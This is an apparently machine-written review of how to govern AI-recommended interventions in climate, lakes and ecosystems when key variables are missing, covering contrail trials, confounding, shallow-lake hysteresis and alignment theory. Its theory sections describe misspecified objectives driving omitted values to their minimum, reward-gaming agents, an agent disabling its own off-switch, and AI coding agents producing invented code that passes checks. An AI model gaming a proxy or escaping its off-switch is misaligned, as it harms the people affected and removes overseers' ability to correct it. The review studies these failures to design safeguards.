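# Governing AI-recommended interventions in Earth systems whose failure modes are unknown

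## AI advice on changing the environment, and the problem of missing variables

An Earth-system intervention is a deliberate change to climate, ocean, water or ecosystem processes, large enough to have effects beyond the site where people make it. People already dam rivers, seed clouds and introduce species, while proposals to reflect sunlight back to space remain mostly on paper. Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps to design such interventions, and sometimes to choose when and where to make them. The data and models an AI system works from are incomplete. A missing variable is a quantity that affects the outcome but is absent from the data, the model or the objective used to choose the action. Governing AI-recommended interventions largely means acting sensibly when such variables exist and nobody can list them.

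### From data to decision

Contrail avoidance is a modest example of the whole path from observation to action. Contrails are ice clouds that form behind aircraft in cold, humid air. Most vanish quickly, but some spread and trap heat. Two Google employees, Armada and Vogler (2026), write in *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific* that contrails account for roughly one-third of aviation's climate impact. An aircraft can miss the humid layer by shifting its altitude a little, so a forecast of where those layers lie becomes advice about where to fly.

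*Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of such advice with American Airlines, on eastbound Atlantic flights. The observations were weather data and satellite images. A machine-learning model made local corrections to a global weather forecast and predicted which routes would produce warming contrails. The objective was to minimise cost. If the forecast warming of the usual route exceeded 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, the planning software computed a new route with contrail warming included in the cost, and this route was the proposed action. The dispatcher, who prepares the flight plan, saw it next to the ordinary one. Dispatchers and pilots knew which plan was which, and either could decline the new one.

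Of 1,232 eligible flights, 112 flew the avoidance plan as written. Contrails formed 62.0% less often on those 112 than in the control group, and 11.6% less often across all the eligible flights. The smaller figure is the better measure of the advice's effect, because eligibility was random, whereas dispatchers and pilots chose the 112. Its confidence interval is wide, from about 2% to 20%. The trial found no statistically significant difference in fuel use.

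One of the paper's referees objected that it said too little about errors in atmospheric humidity, a dominant source of error in contrail forecasts, and that a contrail's visible length is only a proxy for warming. Sankar and colleagues responded by describing the forecast in more detail and adding a second estimate of warming. The two estimates put the reduction in warming on the 112 flights at 69.3% and 83.0%. These figures come from a model, although the contrails themselves were observed by satellite.

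### Four ways for a variable to drop out

The referee's complaints concern two different stages, the data and the objective. A variable can also be missing from the model, or the proposed action can be outside the range of the data.

Some quantities have never been measured because no instrument can measure them. Rain forms in warm clouds when droplets collide and merge, and nobody can yet follow those collisions over time inside a cloud. Lamb (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?*, therefore judged AI-written rain formulas against a detailed simulation of droplets. A formula that matches the simulation perfectly will also reproduce any errors the simulation makes about real clouds.

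In other cases the model lacks a quantity that scientists can measure. This matters especially for emulators, machine-learning models that imitate a slower physical model or past observations. The four standard variables in ClimateBench, a dataset for training climate emulators, do not capture the effect of reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (2025) had to add an input for the sunlight these particles block in order to include simulations of adding them deliberately. An emulator also inherits the gaps in whatever it copies. *Assessing Emulator Design and Training for Modal Aerosol Microphysics Parameterizations in E3SMv2* (2026) describes a network that reproduces the aerosol formulas already inside a climate model. A high score shows that the network reproduces those formulas accurately, but not necessarily that it represents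 the real atmosphere accurately.

The objective is a third place where a variable can be missing. *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes simulations in which a cooling pattern optimized only for average land temperature removed most of the warming but dried the equator. The model simulated rainfall, but the objective didn't include it.

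Finally, the action may lie outside the range of the data. Doug McNeall of the UK Met Office says in *Experts* (Tandon, 2026) that ordinary climate projection has this problem, because future climates lie beyond the observational record. Simulations can extend the range, but standard scenarios also have limits. *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (2026) tests emulators on a ratio of greenhouse gases to aerosols that the standard scenarios do not produce. Strictly speaking, such data lack variation rather than a variable. A quantity that hardly changed in the training record looks irrelevant until an intervention changes it.

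### Why some failures have no probability

A known risk is a failure that people have identified and whose frequency they can estimate from experience. Needless detours are a known risk of contrail avoidance, because Sankar and colleagues estimate that about 90% of flights never cross air humid enough for a lasting contrail.

A known uncertainty is a quantity that people have identified but do not know precisely. For example, *legoESM* (Gentine, Balwada and colleagues, 2026) reports that the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is still uncertain at the level of about 50%. Researchers can assign probabilities to the possible values of such a quantity by comparing models or asking experts. They may disagree about the probabilities while agreeing on which quantity they are estimating.

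An unknown failure mode is a way of going wrong that nobody has identified, so nobody can assign it a probability of its own. A probability distribution divides a total of 1 among a list of possible outcomes. An outcome missing from the list gets no probability, and the listed outcomes get too much, by an amount nobody can calculate. An analyst can add "something else" to the list and assign it 5%. Where people have done much the same thing many times, the rate of past surprises gives that figure some support, but a first attempt at a new kind of intervention has no such history. The figure also wouldn't help anyone decide what to measure or estimate how bad the damage might be.

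The book chapter *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* draws a related contrast between a predictable "small" world, which people master from outside, and an uncertain "large" one, in which they are entangled with the processes they try to change. Machine learning works best in the small world, where future conditions resemble the training data, but a large enough intervention moves the system out of that world.

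### Limits that need no list of failures

Better data can reduce a known uncertainty, but protecting against unknown failure modes requires rules that help even if nobody has anticipated the failure. Four terms recur in proposals for such rules.

Staging means enlarging an intervention in steps, where managers take each step only if the results so far meet conditions they set in advance, so growth in phases alone is not staging. Google and the airline Cathay Pacific began with more than 100 targeted flights, over 80 of which followed avoidance routes, and then moved to a larger phase. Armada and Vogler report that the first phase cut contrail warming by an estimated 40%, but they mention no threshold the cut had to reach before the larger phase could begin.

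A bound is a fixed limit on an intervention's size, area, duration or rate of change. The American Airlines trial, for example, included only eastbound flights.

Reversibility is how fully and how quickly the system returns to its earlier state after the intervention ends. Contrail avoidance is about as reversible as an intervention can be, since an airline can go back to its old routes the next day. Releasing a fish species into a lake is almost irreversible.

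A stopping rule is a condition, written down beforehand, that ends or suspends the intervention. The dispatcher's freedom to refuse a route is not a stopping rule, because the dispatcher judges each flight separately. A stopping rule for the same trial might suspend all avoidance routes if they increased fuel use by more than 2%.

None of these measures fully solves the problem of missing variables. A stopping rule works only if the harm shows up in a variable that someone is monitoring, and a small-scale stage can reveal only the effects that occur at that scale and during that stage.

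### Reflecting sunlight

Some interventions are easier to reverse than others with the same purpose. Solar radiation modification (SRM) cools the Earth by reflecting more sunlight. In one form, stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), operators would release fine particles in the upper atmosphere. In another, marine cloud brightening (MCB), they would spray sea-salt particles into low clouds over the ocean to make the clouds whiter. If operators stopped after discovering an unexpected harm, MCB particles would be gone within about a week, but SAI particles would remain in the stratosphere and keep acting for about a year or more. Suddenly stopping either method at large scale could also cause rapid warming, known as termination shock. SAI could begin to lower the global average temperature within months, according to *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026), but its regional effects on rainfall remain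 uncertain. For some places, some models project more rain and others less.

### What AI does in this field in late 2026

Much of the current work is on the Earth system models themselves. Gentine and colleagues wrote the specification for legoESM, a simulation of atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice with more than 160 interchangeable formulas for individual processes, and used AI agents to write almost all of the code. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, for instance by writing code, running it and revising it based on the results. The code was mostly good but contained invented or mistaken elements, some of them subtle. The team had a second AI model from a different company review the code, tested the equations against cases with known answers, and compared components with trusted older programs. These checks are strong against departures from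 established science but offer much less protection against something that established science has also missed.

Lamb measured more exactly how well agents do without help. Ten language models each made ten attempts at a formula for rain formation, revising it over four rounds of automated feedback. Of the 100 results, 19 beat the most accurate published formula. After Lamb retuned that formula's coefficients to the data, only two still beat it, and only slightly.

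In a second exercise, the models turned published formulas into code. For one set of formulas from 1974, they received Parts I and II of the original series, but the rate equations are in Part IV. Even so, 74 of 100 attempts passed every structural test: the code ran, conserved mass and remained stable. These tests cannot detect that the input lacked the key equations.

Practitioners stress how much agents speed up their work. At a meeting described in Columbia Climate School's *Event Recap* (2026), Ignacio Lopez Gomez of Google Research said that an agent-based project had produced a forecasting system for California in one to two months, and that it outperformed the state's operational forecasts. Another speaker warned of "silent failures" when agents convert old code. A third described a resident who used an AI agent's analysis of heatwaves to get sprinkler caps for local fire hydrants,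 so AI advice led to a physical change with very few steps in between. Agents have also moved into analysis. *ClimAgent* (2026) presents a system for answering open-ended questions about climate data, and *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026) predicts that agents will change how researchers run models and verify results, as well as how they write models.

Emulators are further along. William Collins of the University of East Anglia told Tandon that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts issues AI forecasts alongside its conventional ones. For climate, *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* presents a dataset of 33,739 simulated years from ten climate models, the first for machine learning to include stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). Gentine and colleagues point out that emulators mainly reproduce the relation between inputs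 and outputs without representing the mechanisms behind it. This makes them less suited to predicting what happens under conditions nobody has seen. AI-designed cooling strategies like the one by Dubey and colleagues exist only in simulation.

### Advice that people have followed

The contrail trials are the clearest cases of AI advice carried out in the open air, but they are small. About 200 flights followed contrail-avoidance routes in the American Airlines and Cathay Pacific trials combined. American Airlines has not made the practice routine, according to the newspaper The Republic.

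Cloud seeding, the release of particles into clouds to bring on rain, happens on a larger scale, but AI's role in it is hard to establish. The United Arab Emirates flies about 300 seeding missions a year, and an official quoted in Kumar's *UAE* credits AI tools with helping to find suitable conditions. Another official told Khaleej Times that operations were still manual and that AI would guide the operators in future. In the United States, the seeding company Rainmaker has partnered with the forecasting firm Atmo and plans to use AI forecasts to decide when to seed, according to Meteorological Technology International. Neither field offers an example of AI advice governing a large intervention over years. Dams and irrigation networks, where software has long assisted operators, may offer larger examples.

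The ecologist Matthias Rillig, with Armitage and other colleagues, defines algorithmically controlled ecosystems in *Algorithmically-controlled ecosystems and biodiversity* as those where machines or algorithms control at least one key process or property, or which physically contain robots. They expect farms and cities to come first and consider most natural ecosystems unlikely candidates in the foreseeable future. A 2026 paper by Rillig in *Environmental Science & Technology* considers all AI agents, and separates direct effects, where agents manage an ecosystem, from indirect ones, where agents working in finance, construction or transport alter the environment as a side effect. *Are future soils increasingly controlled by artificial agents?* (Rillig, 2026) says that such direct management "is not currently happening" beyond early steps in robotic farming.

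The main claim of *AI agency as a new force in global environmental change* (Rillig, 2026) is that AI agents are a new kind of actor in global environmental change. Humans build them but no longer take each action. Rillig expects the agents to change how existing types of environmental damage are distributed rather than create new types, and thinks the sheer number of agents may make their effects nearly impossible to foresee. Agents that draw on a wide range of data might also make better decisions than people do, but it is unclear who would be responsible for bad decisions. The paper presents no measurements to support these arguments, and the indirect effects it describes would fall outside any rule written for deliberate interventions.

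### The kinds of evidence

There are few AI-recommended interventions to study, so most of the evidence on how to govern them comes from other sources. Theory shows what happens when an optimiser's objective omits something, and why ecosystems may shift abruptly and fail to recover, but it cannot identify the missing variable in a given case. Simulations let researchers try planetary interventions without real consequences, but they only show effects that the model can represent. Tests of language models measure the advice itself. Field experiments involve real organisms and weather, but may be too small or too short to reveal the failure that matters. The longest record comes from ecosystem management, including programmes designed to learn from their own actions and others that went wrong because of a quantity nobody was tracking. Geoengineering adds a handful of outdoor trials, as well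 as treaty decisions that show what rules people have been willing to write before knowing how a large intervention would turn out.

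## What theory says about optimising with variables left out

### A hidden cause in the data

A variable missing from the data can make a harmful action look helpful. Imagine an AI system that advises on a treatment for murky lakes and learns from the records of 100 treated and 100 untreated lakes. Sixty of the treated lakes have clear water, against 40 of the untreated ones, so the system recommends the treatment. The records omit the phosphorus stored in each lake's sediment, which feeds algae. With phosphorus included, the same lakes look like this:

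| | Low phosphorus | High phosphorus | All lakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, clear water | 56 of 80 (70%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 60 of 100 |
| Untreated, clear water | 16 of 20 (80%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 40 of 100 |

The treatment lowers the chance of clear water by 10 percentage points in both kinds of lake. The treated group looks better only because it contains 80 low-phosphorus lakes and the untreated group contains 20. Statisticians call this confounding, which occurs when a variable affects both which lakes get the treatment and whether their water is clear.

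More records of the same kind do not help. With 100 lakes in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the apparent benefit runs from about 6 to 34 points. With 10,000 in each group, it would run from about 19 to 21, which is a more precise estimate but still a wrong one. The same records would also arise if the treatment helped every lake by 20 points and phosphorus made no difference, so no analysis of those records alone can distinguish the two cases.

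Randomisation can reveal an intervention's true effect even when an important variable is left out. If a coin toss decides which lakes to treat, both groups will on average contain the same mix of lakes. About 45% of the treated lakes and 55% of the untreated ones would then be clear, a difference that matches the true 10-point harm. Nobody has to measure phosphorus or even suspect that it matters, which makes randomisation useful against unknown failure modes. However, an 80% chance of detecting a harm of this size requires about 400 lakes in each group. An intervention that affects the whole stratosphere can't be tested this way because there is only one Earth.

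Where randomisation is impossible, analysts can calculate the range of effects consistent with the data, an approach called partial identification. Suppose managers had treated all 200 lakes. Of the 100 they actually treated, 60% would still be clear, but anywhere from 0% to 100% of the others could have been clear, so the overall figure lies between 30% and 80%. If they had treated none, it would lie between 20% and 70%. The effect of treatment is between a 40-point harm and a 60-point benefit. For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so managers can't use it to settle whether to treat.

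To narrow the range, an analyst has to assume something about how strong the hidden variable is. If the treatment has the same effect in both kinds of lake, the error in the simple comparison is the difference between the two groups' shares of low-phosphorus lakes, multiplied by the effect of low phosphorus on clarity. Here the error is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 points, so a 10-point harm looks like a 20-point benefit. An ecologist who believed that neither factor could exceed 0.4 would cap the error at 16 points and wrongly conclude that the treatment helps. A limit on an unidentified variable is hard to defend, so it is safer to report how strong a hidden variable would have to be to reverse the advice.

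### An objective that leaves something out

If an objective leaves out something that matters, perfect data would not fix the gap, and better forecasts can even lead to worse decisions. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who can change the world only through a machine. L attributes describe the state of the world, and the person's utility rises with each of them, but physical limits prevent them from all being high at once. The machine's objective, called the proxy, includes only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L. The machine keeps changing the world until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

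If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content, but the same arithmetic could describe a reservoir. Suppose utility is the sum of four attributes, electricity, irrigation, fish and wetlands, and physical limits keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The best state has each attribute at 5, for a total of 20. An operator who maximises only electricity and irrigation raises both to about 7.1. Fish and wetlands drop to their minimum, assumed here to be zero, and the total is 14.1. In the content simulation, utility rose at first and fell later, so early results would have been misleading.

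The main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can become arbitrarily large:

- Moving far enough in any direction makes the world either physically impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. For any utility level, however bad, there is some floor for that attribute such that, if the true floor is lower still, optimisation is certain to push utility down to that level.

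Together these conditions are enough, whatever algorithm the machine uses and whichever J attributes the proxy includes. Diminishing returns are a typical way to meet the compactness condition. For example, each extra unit of electricity adds less utility for the resources it takes, until another unit is no longer worth those resources.

### Whether an ecosystem meets the conditions

The assumption of limited resources mostly holds. Water that goes to turbines and fields at the wrong time of year is not available to a wetland. Some measures improve several things at once, which the model also allows until the system reaches its physical limit. Compactness is also plausible, since few people would accept a dead river, however much electricity they got in return.

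The assumption that more is always better fits Earth systems less well. A river can have too much or too little water, salt or nutrients. An analyst can get around this by defining the attribute as closeness to an ideal level.

The floor condition is the hardest to satisfy. Fish biomass can't fall below zero, so losing fish can't reduce utility without limit. The theorem's most extreme conclusion therefore does not apply to most ecosystems, although a loss that stops at local extinction is still serious. Real programmes also run out of money or permission long before they maximise any quantity.

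The model makes recovery look too easy. Its attributes have no dynamics of their own, so an operator who noticed the missing fish could bring them back by returning the water. Real ecosystems may show hysteresis, meaning that reversing a shift takes a larger change than the one that caused it.

### Objectives that mention everything

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports a criticism of the theorem that Neth made in 2026. Neth found the theorem insightful but pointed out that it covers only proxies that drop some attributes entirely. A proxy might instead be wrong because it responds to every attribute in a simplified way.

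Cross and colleagues show that such proxies can also be catastrophic. In their simplest model, training guarantees that the machine's valuation differs from people's in at most a certain share of all possible states. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic valuation can meet this guarantee whenever the permitted share covers at least one state. Their example is a railway junction with two switches, which have four possible settings. The machine values three settings correctly and gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. Twenty such switches have over a million settings, so even an error rate of one in a million would allow a catastrophic valuation. The result does not establish how often training would produce one.

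An objective can also reward a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that can reach a valuable goal only by passing through a slightly undesirable intermediate state. After each visit to the goal, the agent must wait a long time before trying again. If the objective gives the intermediate state even a twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent stays there permanently, which is the worst possible outcome. Similarly, if managers lower a lake so that plants can take root, an objective that rewarded low water for its own sake might keep the lake half empty.

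Designers can usually correct an objective once they have seen how it fails. The trouble, according to Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, is that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude beforehand. They calculate the minimum information about people's preferences that an objective must contain for a highly capable agent to pursue it safely:

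information ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is a capable agent's probability of success when it tries to bring about the outcome it can most reliably achieve. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If p is one in a million, the objective needs a million times D. The basic proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. That is too pessimistic for a lake, where slightly different phosphorus levels usually have similar results. An extension groups similar outcomes together, but the authors argue that the requirement would usually remain prohibitive.

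### Holding the rest constant, or checking often

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is an objective that refers to the whole state of the world. The machine still improves only J attributes but must keep all the others exactly as they were, so any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. For the reservoir, this means producing more electricity without taking anything from the fish or wetlands. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that holding a large and unknown set of attributes constant is very difficult.

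The other remedy is to update the proxy over time. At regular intervals, a person checks the state of the world and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the machine off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the machine could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first check, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The remedy therefore depends on the assumption that the machine is efficient, meaning that it takes from omitted attributes only what it needs for the proxy.

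Under that assumption, the person should choose the J attributes with the highest sensitivity. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by how much that increase uses up the available resources. Close enough to the current state, any gain in this proxy is also a gain in true utility. Outside that zone the ranking of attributes may change, so the person has to review it before the machine gets there:

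maximum speed of change × time between reviews ≤ size of the safe zone

The theory gives a mathematical argument for making changes in stages and limiting how fast they are made. Suppose that gains were guaranteed as long as a river diversion changed the flow by less than 10%. With yearly reviews, the diversion could grow by up to 10 percentage points a year. If its effects on fish took five years to appear, a yearly review would reveal too little, and the safe rate would fall to 2 points a year.

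The guarantee depends on the reviewer knowing every attribute that matters and how sensitive utility is to each. It therefore covers known variables that were left out of the objective, perhaps because they are hard to specify, but not variables that nobody has thought of. Staging may still help with those, since smaller steps usually do less damage, but the theorem doesn't show how small the steps should be.

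### Making an agent prefer reversible actions

Several researchers have tried to build caution into the agent itself. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. They usually subtract a penalty for side effects from the reward for the task.

*Relative reachability* penalises an agent for cutting off future possibilities. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define R(x; y) as how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, on a scale from 0 to 1. They compare the current state s with a baseline state b:

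penalty = average over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

If delays don't count and an action makes four out of ten states permanently unreachable, the penalty is 0.4. An earlier measure gave the maximum penalty for any irreversible action, so breaking one vase carried the same penalty as breaking a hundred.

The choice of baseline strongly affects how an agent behaves. Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in gridworlds, simulated boards of at most a few dozen squares. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. With the same baseline, an agent managing a forest might try to stop natural changes there. When the baseline was a world where the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the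 belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

However, doing nothing is not always safe. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent driving on a motorway. Similarly, suddenly stopping large-scale SRM could cause a termination shock.

*Attainable utility preservation* looks at goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could still earn after taking action a in state s:

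penalty = sum over all goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

The agent scales this penalty, multiplies it by a number λ that sets how cautious the agent should be, and subtracts the result from its task reward. The penalty counts increases in ability as well as decreases, which discourages the agent from disabling its own off-switch. A version with a perfect model of its surroundings passed all five gridworld tests, while relative reachability passed three. The auxiliary goals were random, and in one test five of them were enough to prevent the side effect. The paper concludes that the abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together, so protecting arbitrary goals often protects the right one too.

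*Reversibility-aware reinforcement learning* estimates whether the agent can undo an action. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) define an action's degree of reversibility within K steps as the highest probability, over all ways of behaving afterwards, of returning to the original state in that time. This is hard to calculate, so they train a neural network to predict which of two observations came first. If it can't, the change probably happens in both directions. If one observation always comes first, the change is probably irreversible. One version of the method penalises actions that appear irreversible, and another blocks them.

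The order of events can be a misleading guide to reversibility if the agent always behaves in the same way, so Grinsztajn and colleagues rely on varied behaviour. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that a fixed time window misses any return that takes longer, which would matter for a lake that needs decades to recover. It instead estimates reversibility from experience and adds a rollback operation, which is possible in software but not in a lake.

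*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) describes a system that learns how many steps separate any two states in its data, up to a maximum. The system classifies a state as irreversible if the data contain no recorded way out of it, so nobody has to label it a failure. It would also classify a state as irreversible if nobody had yet tried to leave it.

### What the agent does not represent

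All of these methods measure side effects using only the variables that the system represents. Suppose a treated lake becomes murky and clears again five years later, but its native mussels have died out. A system that tracks only water clarity will record a complete return to the original state. Relative reachability cannot distinguish clear water with mussels from clear water without them, and none of the random goals in attainable utility preservation can involve mussels.

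Lindner and colleagues describe a similar case where the variable is present but too crude. An AI system running a chemical plant is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, so it may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Making the penalty larger doesn't help, because the system will keep choosing the toxic reaction until the penalty is so large that it shuts the plant down.

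Representing everything in detail doesn't solve the problem either. In a chaotic system such as the weather, any small action eventually changes the exact state, so a detailed measure would penalise almost everything the agent did. A coarser description avoids some of these penalties but may leave out the variable that matters. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of different outcomes with and without the agent, instead of comparing two exact histories. Climate scientists already describe climate as a distribution of weather, but the idea was not yet a working method when Lindner and colleagues wrote.

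Recent work on AI agents has not removed the problem. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines a side effect as a change to external components, such as databases or financial ledgers, that a contract has designated in advance. This is practical for insurance, but changes to any other component don't count. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a finding by Li that leading agents repeated an action in 56–74% of episodes where the result of the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice. An agent managing an ecosystem that responds slowly could make the same mistake, adding a second dose because the first has not visibly worked yet.

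The result with random goals is the best reply to the objection. The penalty will reflect some of the harm to an unrepresented variable if that harm also reduces the agent's ability to do things it does represent. Losing mussels that filter the water may eventually affect its clarity, but losing a rare orchid may affect nothing the system measures. Turner and colleagues speculate that a few relevant goals would be enough even when the agent can observe only part of its environment, but their experiments did not test this. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers and make the agent more cautious after each observed loss. The overseers could include an ecologist who knows about orchids, but this would help only with losses that someone observes.

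### Stopping short of the maximum

Another protection is to limit how hard the system optimises. When an adviser picks the best-looking option out of thousands, it tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that the damage depends on how common very large errors are. A high score still indicates a good option if these errors are rare enough compared with real differences between the options, but if they are common, the highest scores come mostly from errors and further optimisation makes the true result worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines the worst case as one where the true goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises. Nobody can measure how common large errors are for a kind of intervention that has never been tried.

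Moderate optimisation can still be useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves, under a mild condition, that however little information people can give about their preferences, some objective and some level of optimisation will do better than acting without any information about the world. The proof doesn't identify that level. The paper also treats this baseline as harmless, but in a warming climate, carrying on as before causes damage of its own.

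Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2016, which chooses at random from the top-scoring share of actions instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose there are 1,000 possible actions and the system picks at random from the top 100. Each of those 100 has a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen, compared with 1 in 1,000 if the system picked at random from the whole list. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of a random choice from the whole list, even for kinds of harm that nobody has identified. This guarantee is useful only if a random choice from the whole list would be fairly safe. Decades of records might establish that for water releases from an existing dam, but no such records exist for a first attempt to cool the planet.

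## Why ecosystems can shift abruptly and fail to return

Returning the water people took from a wetland may not bring back its plants and animals. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, C. S. Holling (1973) explained such failures by distinguishing stability from resilience, which ecologists had often treated as one property. Stability is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster it returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. Resilience is a system's ability to absorb change and persist with the same relationships among its parts.

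A system can have high resilience and low stability. The spruce budworm, an insect of eastern Canadian forests, is usually rare, but when Holling wrote, it had broken out six times since the early 1700s. An outbreak requires both mature fir trees and a run of dry years. It kills much of the fir, which gives spruce and birch room to grow, and then young fir comes up again. Budworm numbers fluctuate enormously, but these fluctuations keep all three kinds of tree in the forest.

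The fisheries of the North American Great Lakes were fairly steady but not very resilient. Before 1930, intensive fishing of sturgeon, herring and whitefish produced high catches for a long time, and then the populations suddenly collapsed. They did not recover when fishing eased.

Holling's explanation relies on the domain of attraction, the set of conditions from which a system returns to the same state. A large disturbance can push the system out of its domain, causing a regime shift, an abrupt and lasting change to another state. A slow change can also shrink the domain until an ordinary disturbance is enough to push the system out. Holling therefore advised managers to keep their options open, preserve variety across a region and expect surprises. This advice doesn't depend on accurate forecasts, although Holling admitted that measuring resilience would take immense knowledge.

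### A lake in one equation

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of Eutrophication for Lakes Subject to Potentially Irreversible Change*, analysed regime shifts with a model of a lake polluted by phosphorus. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, write the model in this form:

dx/dt = a − bx + x² / (1 + x²)

Here x is the phosphorus in the water, a is the inflow from farms and sewage, and b is the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus. The last term is phosphorus that returns to the water from the sediment. It is tiny in clear water, rises steeply as x increases and then levels off. All the quantities are rescaled, so they have no units.

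The lake is in equilibrium when inflow and recycling together equal losses. With b = 0.6 and a = 0.1, this happens at three levels of phosphorus: 0.33, 0.5 and 1. The lake can settle at 0.33, where it is clear, or at 1, where it is turbid. The middle value is a tipping point. If a storm raises phosphorus to 0.45, the lake clears again, but if it raises phosphorus to 0.55, the lake becomes turbid.

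The clear lake can thus absorb a jump of up to 0.17. At a slightly lower inflow of 0.095, it would settle at 0.28 and could absorb a jump of up to 0.33. A 5% increase in inflow barely changes the water but halves the disturbance the lake can withstand.

If inflow keeps rising, the clear state and the tipping point meet and disappear, and the lake turns turbid even without a storm. This happens where losses and recycling increase equally fast with x, or b = 2x / (1 + x²)². Solving this equation for two values of b gives very different lakes:

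| Loss rate b | Turns turbid when inflow exceeds | Phosphorus before and after | Clears when inflow falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.102 | 0.41 and 1.02 | 0.090 |
| 0.45 | 0.054 | 0.26 and 1.83 | No inflow is low enough |

With b = 0.6, the lake shows hysteresis. Cutting inflow back to 0.101 does not clear the water, because the sediment now releases much more phosphorus than before.

With b = 0.45, the lake would stay turbid, at x = 1.60, even if the inflow stopped completely. When the inflow a is zero, a turbid equilibrium requires b = x / (1 + x²), and the right-hand side can take any value up to 0.5. Any lake with b below 0.5 therefore has a turbid state that persists without inflow. To restore the lake, managers would have to remove phosphorus from the water until x fell below 0.63, or change b itself. Mäler and colleagues suggest that releasing certain fish might change b.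 In a lake with b above about 0.65, phosphorus rises and falls smoothly with the inflow, without an abrupt shift.

Whether an intervention can be undone thus depends on b, which combines the loss rate, the maximum rate of recycling and the phosphorus level at which recycling reaches half that maximum. Mäler and colleagues note that estimates of such parameters vary considerably from lake to lake. Suppose managers who have not measured b let the inflow rise from 0.05 to 0.06. Phosphorus rises from 0.10 to 0.13 if b is 0.6, but from 0.18 to 1.86 if b is 0.45, and in the second case no later cut in inflow will return it to its earlier level.

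Small steps are less protective than they seem, because a lake that has just passed its threshold changes slowly at first. If b is 0.45 and inflow rises from 0.05 to 0.055, phosphorus takes about 60 time units to go from 0.18 to 0.30, and then about 30 more to reach 1. By contrast, a clear lake far from the threshold undoes about two-thirds of a small disturbance in 3 time units. Managers who waited 10 units before the next step would probably conclude that the last one was safe. The slow change also gives them time to correct the mistake, because the lake recovers if they return inflow to 0.05 before phosphorus passes 0.33. A stopping rule could use that time only if it responds to slow drift as well as visible damage.

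An optimiser can recommend a dangerous phosphorus inflow even when it has the correct value of b. Mäler and colleagues weigh the benefits of farming against the damage from phosphorus, and for b = 0.6 their best constant inflow is 0.1, about 2% below the point where the lake turns turbid. Their calculation assumes that nothing varies and nobody makes mistakes. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock found that the best inflow is usually lower when the calculation includes weather, delays in policy or uncertainty about the lake.

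### Thresholds in real lakes

Hysteresis also occurs in real ecosystems. In Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, underwater plants disappeared in the late 1960s when phosphorus exceeded 0.20 milligrams per litre, and they returned only after it had dropped below 0.10. Recovery was delayed mainly because wind and bottom-feeding fish kept stirring up mud. A model that tracked only phosphorus could have reproduced the delay without including its main cause.

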